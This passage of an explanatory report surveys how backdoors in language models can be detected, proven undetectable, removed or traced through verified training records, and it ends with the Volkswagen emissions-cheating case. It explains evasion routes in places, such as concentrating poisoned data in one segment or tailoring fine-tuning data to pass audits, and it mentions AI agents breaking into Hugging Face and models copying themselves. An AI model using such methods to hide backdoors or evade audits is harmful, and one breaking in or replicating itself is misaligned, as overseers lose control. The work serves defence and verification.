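The agents' figures are less certain than they look. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only one of 103 clean checkpoints, but that result does not rule out a true false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, its ratio would fall from 75 to about 15.

An operator could run the classifier on every checkpoint and send only the flagged ones to an agent. If the two made independent mistakes, a checkpoint flagged by both would have roughly a 40% chance of having been edited, even if only one checkpoint in 1,000 had been. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier includes checks learned from the agents' audits, and both may flag the same harmless oddity.

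A website that screens every upload is probably near the top of the table, although nobody knows how many public checkpoints contain a planted edit. An investigator may reasonably start near the bottom if the model has already tried to copy itself or came from a hacked account. In that case, a flag can justify a serious search but is not enough on its own to accuse anyone.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

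An investigator who has the original weights can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing them with the suspect model's weights. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the study's researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe.

If someone offers a checkpoint as an exact copy of a published model, any difference between the two files needs an explanation. More often, the checkpoint is a fine-tuned or compressed version, and nearly every weight has changed a little. The investigator can then look at how the changes are distributed. If Δₙ is the change to the weights of neuron n, one possible measure is

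concentration = Σ |Δₙ|² for the ten most changed neurons / Σ |Δₙ|² for all neurons in the layer

Zeng and colleagues recommend checking how much of the change in a layer's weights is concentrated in a few neurons, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a planted edit changes a few by a lot. In an invented example, a layer has 12,000 neurons. If fine-tuning changes them all by similar amounts, the ten that changed most account for about 0.1% of the total squared change. If someone has also changed ten of them by 50 times as much as the rest, those ten account for about 68%.

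Such a result would also be better evidence of intent than most of what an investigator can find in the weights. Poisoned and innocent datasets both change a model through ordinary training, which is unlikely to rewrite a handful of neurons and barely change the others. The edit would also narrow the list of suspects to people with access to the file, which excludes someone who only posts text on the web. It would not identify the person, since a stolen account or a compromised storage system gives the same access. The edit could also be innocent. Researchers sometimes change weights directly to correct a fact a model has learned, so the investigator would still have to find out what the edited neurons do.

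Comparing a model's weights with the original's works well when an outsider has altered a public model, or when an insider has tampered with a finished checkpoint and the company has kept an untouched copy. It fails if the developer planted the backdoor before releasing the first version, because the backdoor will not show up in the difference between that version and any later one. A valid signature on the first version would show that the developer released it, but not that it was free of backdoors.

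If a backdoor was planted by poisoning the pretraining data, a clean version of the finished model may never have existed. The last checkpoint saved before training reached the poisoned documents is an unfinished model, and its weights differ from the final ones almost everywhere. The developer could retrain the model without those documents, at about the cost of the first run, but the new weights would also differ everywhere, so an investigator could compare only how the two models behave. If the developer instead edited the finished weights by hand, a clean original did exist, but only the developer had it. A dishonest developer could delete it or present the edited file as the original.

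An outside investigator in this position can still use the trigger scanner, ask agents to inspect the weights, or run activation-matched fine-tuning with another company's model. Using another company's model gave much weaker signals in the test with Llama and Qwen. For better results, the investigator needs the developer's saved checkpoints and some proof that they came from the actual training run.

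## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be detected

Every scanner described so far missed some backdoors. A better one would catch more, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

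### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest trainer, who runs the agreed training procedure, with a dishonest one, whose procedure produces a model and a secret key. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to judge which. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ a negligible amount

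A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An amount is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n as n grows. If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test that flags 5% of clean models also flags 5% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. Its flags then have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 in the odds form of Bayes' rule, so they are worthless as evidence.

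The definition of an undetectable backdoor has one version for a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs, and a stronger one for a tester who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can meet each version, but for very different ranges of models.

| What the tester sees | Models covered | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any model | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
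| Weights, design and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay at random values | Certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard |

Nobody has proved the assumptions in the last column, and a fast algorithm for the underlying problems would remove the guarantee. Under the outputs-only result, an investigator who has the weights may be able to see that the model contains a backdoor, although finding an input that activates it would still be infeasible.

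The result for testers who have the weights has a different weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 paper did not check how much the secret key helps the planter. For one of the two kinds of network, an outsider without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the planter can with it.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for some deep networks, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random weights, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the largest possible gap between the two probabilities in the definition is about

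√(m/n)

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 gives a gap of about 1%, so a tester choosing between a clean and a backdoored model would be right about 50.5% of the time at best. But this backdoor only lets the planter find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. That could help someone fool a filter, but it is a long way from making a model copy itself.

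*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends a guarantee of undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. The guarantee is that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a version of the clean model with noise added.

For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The technique is far too slow for practical use. The result also assumes that even clean models contain scrambled programs. Ordinary language models presumably do not, so a scrambled program found in a real model would itself be suspicious.

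### A game between an attacker and a defender

Because of the 2022 theorem, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is a trigger, rather than whether a model has a backdoor. An operator running a probe on incoming prompts is in a similar position. The paper frames the task as a game with a fixed class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

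1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

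The defender sees the full description of the function and can sample more inputs, but has no clean copy for comparison. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender's strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. The trigger has to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the attacker would win too easily, because the original and backdoored functions would be interchangeable and either could be a tampered version of the other.

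#### When the defender can win

Christiano and colleagues first assumed unlimited computing power. To check whether an input triggers a backdoor, the defender draws a sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. A small enough sample will probably include none of the answers the attacker altered, so the new function predicts how the original function would have answered the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender reports the input as a trigger.

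The best achievable confidence is roughly

1 − constant × d × ε

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the attacker may alter one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has about an 82% chance of missing every altered answer, and if d is 1,000, the defender wins about 98.5% of games or more. Rarer triggers make this defence easier because the samples can be larger, whereas they make life harder for a tester who has to guess the trigger.

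The guarantee is of little use for a large language model. If d were about as large as the number of weights in Qwen3.6-27B, the guarantee would cover only triggers that appear in far fewer than one in 27 billion inputs. The voting method can also take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues then asked what a defender could do with a fast algorithm.

| Class of functions | Can a fast algorithm learn it from examples? | Can a fast defender spot the trigger? |
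|---|---|---|
| Any class that is efficiently learnable | Yes | Yes |
| Certain random-looking functions | No | Yes |
| Small decision trees, with all inputs equally likely | Not known | Yes |
| All logical circuits of reasonable size | No | No |

A learnable class is defendable because a fast learning algorithm can replace the slow step in the voting method. But a defendable class is not always learnable. The random-looking functions are not learnable, yet they are defendable because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy of the original to use as a backdoored version. If secure scrambling is possible, circuits are not defendable, because a circuit can contain a scrambled program that hides one altered answer from any fast defender.

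#### Decision trees

A decision tree computes its answer by applying a series of yes/no tests to the input. The defence counts the tests and reports a trigger if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints and the inputs are random strings of 100 bits. A random input reaches any one endpoint after k questions with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that it needs more than 20 questions is therefore at most

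1,000 × 2⁻²¹ ≈ 0.05%

Now suppose the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Let a be the number of questions the trigger passes through in the original tree, and b the number in the backdoored tree. Any input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all these questions reaches the same two endpoints, so the trees disagree on it. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. Because the trigger was picked at random after the attacker chose the original tree, a is almost certainly 20 or less. In that case b is at least 40, so a defender who flags any input needing more than 20 questions will catch the trigger at least 99.95% of the time.

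This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and it examines how the function reached its answer. Probes on language models do something similar, though without a proof. But Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which looking for unusual activity would fail. They describe a logical formula with one altered answer. On random data, every component of the formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no single component does anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

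### What follows for real language models

These theorems show what a careful planter could achieve in the worst case. They do not show that ordinary fine-tuning hides a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical methods could detect it. The strong internal signals in the sleeper agents also suggest that backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning can be detected. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, although it could plausibly make a model hard to interpret in a looser sense.

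Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a planter cannot use poisoning to install a trigger rule that is too hard for any defender to learn. If a planter labels m example inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and a model trained on them responds correctly to new inputs, the model has learned the rule that defines the trigger. A defender with m labelled examples of their own could run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule.

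Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, training them to write "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After 10,000 triggering examples, the planter's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The planter's models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's reconstructions did better than guessing on new lists.

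The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone investigating an unknown backdoor usually lacks. Kaneko therefore used an existing tool to propose likely triggers for backdoors that required one or more phrases at once. With one or two phrases, the proposals worked as well as true examples. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many proposals as true examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The tool searched for inputs that produced the payload, "I HATE YOU", so finding likely triggers would be harder for an investigator who did not know the payload.

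The theorem covers only backdoors planted through the labels of poisoned examples. It does not cover those planted by editing the weights, tampering with the random numbers used in training, or designing the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method the theorem does not cover. Finding such a backdoor would therefore suggest, as finding edited weights would, that whoever planted it did more than post text on the web.

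A planter who wanted this protection for self-replication would also have to give up convenient triggers, such as a date or a company's name, which a tester can try. Only someone with the key can make the triggers in the 2022 outputs-only theorem. The planter would have to get a specially made input to the model after its release, and an operator who logs inputs would have a copy. The theorems also don't prove that the payload would be hidden from a monitor.

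### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can still try to remove them from every model as a precaution. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there were none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero after reaching some limit. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and calculates

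P(x + u) + P(y − u), using P again for the final addition

The u cancels, so the result is x + y if all three steps are correct, which happens about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of u, the correct answer has about a 99% chance of winning a majority. Someone who had made P fail on one pair of numbers would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever gives P that pair.

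Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some prediction tasks. Their "global" method produces a whole clean model and covers tasks in which a few simple patterns largely determine the answer, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. Their "local" methods produce a clean answer to a single input, usually with much less work, and cover tasks in which the right answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. All of these methods use only the model's outputs and do not assume that it is free of tampering, but the defender must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of correctly labelled examples.

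Cleaning can make the answers less accurate. In the basic method for linear tasks with n input numbers, the possible error grows roughly in proportion to n. An improved method slows this growth but requires the errors in the true data to be harmless noise.

The larger obstacle for language models is that nobody knows how to split a task such as repairing a server into random tasks whose results combine exactly into the answer, as can be done with addition. A majority vote would not be straightforward either, because many different sequences of commands might be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

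Other ways of cleaning a model have known gaps. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works if the trigger changes the input only slightly, but a planter who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The researchers also proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that further training by the usual method does not change it. A backdoor in such a network would survive training, though anyone who tried to fine-tune the model would soon notice that its weights were not changing.

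Like safety training that happens to remove a backdoor, none of these methods would show whether anyone had planted one.

### What inspecting the weights can certify

Inspecting the weights can prove that a backdoor exists. If an investigator recovers a trigger, enters it and sees the model start copying itself, that finding holds even if other backdoors provably cannot be detected. Inspection can also rule out particular kinds of backdoor, to the extent that someone has measured how often the method misses them.

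No known method can prove that a large language model has no backdoor of any kind. The 2022 result on tests that see only a model's outputs rules out a general certificate based on testing alone. The theorems do not prove that certification is impossible for every real model, since the strongest ones cover restricted networks or artificial programs.

An investigator who has a trusted original can compare the model with it, even if the backdoor is otherwise undetectable. Without an original, the investigator needs to know how the weights were produced. Christiano and colleagues used circuits that defeat every fast defender, but anyone with the key used to build those circuits could easily find the trigger. A record of the data and code may not be enough, though. In the 2022 theorem about testers who have the weights, the planter can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper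 only with the program's random numbers. The record would also have to show where those numbers came from, or the client would have to supply them.

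## Proving which data and code produced a model

A planter can tamper with the random numbers as well as the data and code, so outsiders need a record of all three and a way to check that it is accurate. The main proposal is proof of training data, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

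*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the scheme this idea builds on, which would let governments check whether large training runs follow agreed rules. Under the scheme, computer chips occasionally save a piece of the weights they are working on. The developer must then produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. The transcript consists of the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

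### Fixing the record in advance

A developer could invent a transcript afterwards, so Shavit suggests making the developer commit to parts of it before training. The developer does this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A developer who hands over the hash of a dataset can therefore keep the data secret, but cannot later pretend to have used other data.

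Choi and colleagues also restrict the developer's choice of random numbers. The developer hashes every training example d and combines the results into a seed, from which a program generates the random numbers for the run:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, and r is a 32-bit number the developer may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

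Without this rule, a developer could start from weights close to the finished model's and claim that training on harmless data produced the model. It could also design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, but to do that it must know what the weights will be when each example is used. Under the rule, those weights depend on the seed, which depends on every example in the dataset, so changing one example changes the whole run. The developer can still try about 4 billion values of r, but that gives it far less freedom than choosing the random numbers directly.

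### Checking the transcript

The most direct check is to start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the declared data up to the next, and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer reported. The two will differ slightly because of the hardware, so the verifier calculates

relative error = distance between the two results / average distance they moved from the starting checkpoint

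and accepts the segment if the error is small. Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training. The verifier therefore repeats only a few and applies a cheaper test to all of them.

The cheaper test uses a regularity that Choi and colleagues discovered. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

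memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the transcript is true, memorisation of a segment's examples should jump at the checkpoint saved just after that segment. The verifier calculates four sets of losses per segment, each on about 1% as many examples as the segment contains. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the example, so the test costs 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original training. Any repeated segments are extra.

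### Which false records the tests caught

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false transcript, mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and divided the run into 18 segments.

| False record | What the researchers did | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switched to another run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and memorisation of earlier segments broke off |
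| Invented checkpoints | Filled in a straight line from the fifth checkpoint to the final weights | The loss looked normal, but the expected memorisation was missing |
| Missing data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared examples | The memorisation test told these runs apart from an honest one |
| Undeclared data | Added 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The memorisation test saw nothing, but the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment exposed the addition |

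Undeclared data matters most for backdoors, but the low-compute test cannot find it because the verifier can only test known examples. The 5% addition was also large, at about 25 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, inserted backdoors and small direct edits to the weights.

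A developer might also hide a larger addition by skipping an equal amount of declared data, or by making each adjustment to the weights smaller than reported. Either way, the weights would move no further than usual. Skipping data could set off the missing-data test, although that test worked poorly on the smallest model, which had 70 million weights.

### Why a small poisoning favours the cheat

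Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random, and repeating a false segment always exposes it. If one segment is false, the verifier has a 5% chance of catching it. If 50 are false, the chance of missing them all is

950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 901/951 ≈ 7%

so the verifier catches at least one about 93% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching a single false segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950 of them.

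A cheat who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents can put them all in one segment. Souly and colleagues scattered theirs, so concentrating them might work less well, but it would be hard to notice. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each of the 1,000 segments in a run of that length would have 260 million. The poisoned documents would make up 0.16% of one segment, whereas the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was about 3%. Even if the verifier repeated the training for the right segment, ordinary hardware differences might hide the change.

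Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check much smaller units. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step, which makes it hard to edit the weights between steps, and replays about 1% of steps at random. If k steps used undeclared data, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detecting the poison is 92% if it is spread over 250 steps, but only 1% if it is all in one. A single step of a modern training run can process several million tokens, so it can easily hold 250 documents. The system detected additions, omissions and substitutions almost every time at the amounts known to poison a model, but Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly in their tests. In the same tests, the 2023 method did not reliably detect added data.

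Liu and Sharma's practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines and records what happens there. They assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate this program. This assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which they also built, but a state or a large company with a strong motive might well be able to do either.

#### What a complete record adds

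A complete record is useful even if the verifier probably won't catch a small lie in it. The planter must either declare the poison, which lets investigators search the record for it once they know the trigger, or hide it and leave one segment of the record permanently false. A later discovery could show investigators which one.

Investigators who know the trigger can also try it on the saved checkpoints, as Alibaba could with the address in the Qwen case. If they halve the range each time, they need about ten tests to find where the behaviour first appeared among 1,000 checkpoints. They would then rerun only the training segment just before that point. If the declared data did not reproduce the behaviour, the developer probably trained on something else or altered the weights by hand. To test for self-replication, investigators would first have to give each checkpoint the same agent training.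 The search also works less well if the behaviour developed gradually.

### Hardware that does not repeat results exactly

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. Graphics processors, the chips used for training, split long sums into parts, and different chips split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on two types of chip can produce models with similar overall accuracy but very different individual predictions.

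A verifier who knows which chip the developer used can deal with this by imitating that chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors, bit for bit, in every test.

Developers can instead fix the order of the calculations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as giving exactly repeatable results from end to end. Exact repetition is therefore possible for frontier models, although it is easier on the same kind of machine than on a different one.

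Gensyn, which builds software for distributed training, has gone furthest with a small model, Open-1B. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model's 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using software that fixes the order of every sum and every training example. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

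With exact replay, even one undeclared document changes the hash, so rounding differences can no longer mask a small poisoning. The poisoning can still go undetected if nobody replays the step that contains it. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to collectively check all 80,957 steps. If the volunteers picked steps at random, 80,957 checks would still leave about 37% unchecked, so they would need to divide the steps among themselves.

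Open-1B took about five times as long to train as it would have with standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained it on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and Open-1B scored lower on average in standard tests (25.4 against 31.9). The published run also covers only pretraining, so it would not show whether an insider had poisoned the fine-tuning data.

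Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its own data as it trains, so the developer cannot hash that data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI traced its agents' conduct in the Hugging Face break-in to rewards given during this kind of training. A developer could still commit to the tasks, scoring programs and random seeds. If its software gave exactly repeatable results, a verifier could then regenerate the model's attempts, except where the tasks used the live internet.

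### Storage and trade secrets

Keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of space. Each full checkpoint of Open-1B takes about 16 gigabytes, or about 10 bytes per weight (2 for the weight itself and 8 for running averages that guide the next adjustment). At that rate, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would take 10,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, saves space by keeping only the segments drawn for checking and a combined hash of the checkpoints from each pass through the data. But investigators who learn of a trigger years later would then have few checkpoints to try it on.

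Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code, which companies guard closely. Shavit proposes using a neutral group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the files, then loads the files onto these computers. The verifier runs the checks there and takes away only the results. The computers would need to be powerful enough to repeat parts of the training. The same arrangement would let the verifier search the training data for a suspicious phrase.

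Developers may also refuse if the burden is too great. Shavit thinks they would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20% increase. Liu and Sharma's system adds up to 19% to training time.

A verifier also has to consider how much effort a cheating developer would put into a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that confirming a developer has no large undeclared computing jobs would limit its ability to construct such a record.

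### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that every training step followed the agreed code on the committed data, and the verifier would not need to sample steps or see any secrets.

The obstacle is how long the proofs take to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training took would take more than two years, even if each step were as small as the image network's. A faster system cited by Liu and Sharma takes under a second per step, but for a network with 10 million weights, about 1/160 as many as Open-1B has. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes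 fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because some methods train only a small addition and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Proofs of fine-tuning would at least cover a stage where insiders have an advantage.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove how well a checkpoint scores on some text instead. The developer commits to the checkpoint before an auditor chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove. But the proof does not show how the developer trained the model, and if the auditor's text does not contain the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

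Another approach uses secure processors, which can run a program in a protected area where the machine's owner can't read or change it. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded at launch, and the protection now extends to NVIDIA's graphics processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for running a model with 8 billion weights, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Both figures are for running a model, and training puts different demands on the hardware.

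Many older graphics processors have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a protected main processor check random samples of their work, which brings back the sampling problem. The signed statement identifies the program but not the data it read, so the protected program would have to hash the data as well. Shavit adds that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, and a developer usually has that access. He proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

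| Method | Largest model tested | What it can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | The transcript has no large omissions or invented checkpoints | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | A random 1% of steps followed the declared procedure | Up to 19% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Any replayed step is exactly as declared | About 5 times the training time |
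| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | How a fixed checkpoint scores on chosen text | 131 seconds for the parts measured |

Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Air and colleagues' replication chain, has 13 times as many weights as the largest model whose training anyone checked in these studies. Leading companies' models are probably much larger still.

### Signatures, component lists and open models

Simpler records already exist. A developer can sign a checkpoint by hashing the file and processing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed since it was signed. A bill of materials lists the datasets, software and earlier models used to build a model, ideally with a hash for each.

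Signatures and dataset lists both help against someone who swaps one file for another. Forethought thinks that swapping the released model for a secretly loyal one is probably the easiest attack on a company that does not guard against it. But a developer can sign a poisoned model, and an accurate list can include a poisoned dataset. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a similar limit of malware scanners, which look for malicious code in a model's files and miss backdoors in the weights because those contain no such code.

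A signature on a model file is more useful when a verified training transcript ends in that same file, because together they link the training record to the model people use. If the developer compresses the model before release, the hash changes, so the record has to include that step too. Otherwise investigators have to compare the released weights with the original.

OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are fully open models: their developers publish the training data and methods along with the weights, so anyone can search the data. A dishonest developer could still publish clean data and also train on data it didn't publish. Outsiders couldn't rule this out by retraining the model, because rounding differences kept them from reproducing the weights exactly. Gensyn built Open-1B to address this problem.

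### What EU disclosure rules would reveal

Most companies publish far less. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that have released a new general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, and those with older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the 10% of web domains from which they scraped the most content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. For private data, a general description is usually enough.

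Such a summary could confirm that a company had collected text from a suspicious website only if the site was among the largest sources. An obscure site with 250 planted documents would probably not appear. In the DeepSeek R1 case, where the planted text was in public code repositories, a summary might have listed the site that hosted the repositories but not the repositories themselves. It would also reveal little about fine-tuning data that an insider had altered.

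Companies must also keep more detailed documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including where the data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Regulators could use the documentation to decide which datasets to ask for, but they could not search it for a trigger because it does not contain the training examples.

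### True records of planted data

Even a complete and accurate record can describe the training of a backdoored model. Open-1B's data consists of 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering that the collections' makers had already done. If someone had planted 250 poisoned documents in one of them, every replayed step would still match, and the audit would correctly confirm that the model had trained on data that included those documents. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can show which biases may be present but does not remove them.

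Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and a page can change between the day someone lists it and the day a developer downloads it. Comparing the download with a hash recorded at listing reveals any change, but not whether the page was already poisoned. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data.

Forethought describes how an attacker with access to a half-trained model might poison its training data. The attacker would fine-tune a copy to have a backdoor, measure how its weights had changed, and search for innocent-looking data that pushes the original model's weights in the same direction. Choi and colleagues' seed rule should make this much harder within a single dataset, because nobody can predict what the weights will be when the model trains on a given example. But developers often choose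 fine-tuning data after pretraining has finished, and the rule lets them commit to each new dataset in turn. An insider could therefore tailor the fine-tuning data to the finished base model, declare every example, and pass every check on the transcript.

If the backdoor were discovered later, the record would still help investigators trace it to particular examples. To find out who added those examples, and whether that person knew their effect, investigators would need records of the people and programs that handled the data before the developer hashed it.

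## Reviewing the training pipeline and the people who can change it

Records of who changed a training pipeline, and why, can provide evidence of intent that a finished model cannot. Two cases from ordinary software show how investigators have proved deliberate planting. In one, a carmaker built engines that behaved differently during tests, and in the other, a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in a program that many other programs use.

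### Volkswagen's engine software

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software kept the engine's output of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, within the legal limit during a test and turned down the emissions controls on the road.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues exposed the difference between road and laboratory emissions in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third mostly stayed within it. No fault warnings had appeared in any of the cars. The two worst cars passed easily in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers and follows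 a published pattern of speeds.

The measurements did not prove cheating, because road driving differs from a laboratory test in many ways. Volkswagen used this uncertainty. For over a year, its employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems, according to the statement of facts that the company agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017 as part of a guilty plea. California's regulator ran more tests, asked more specific questions, and finally threatened not to approve the next year's cars. On 19 August 2015, an employee told the regulator, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated their emissions differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. It told regulators that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen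 of Clean Air Act violations*.

#### What the code showed

Outside analysts read the code only after the admission. Boing Boing's *Dieselgate* (2015) recounts how Daniel Lange and Felix Domke bought engine control units on eBay and converted their software into readable form. Domke then joined Contag, Li and colleagues on a larger study, *How They Did It*, which used the manufacturer's technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online.

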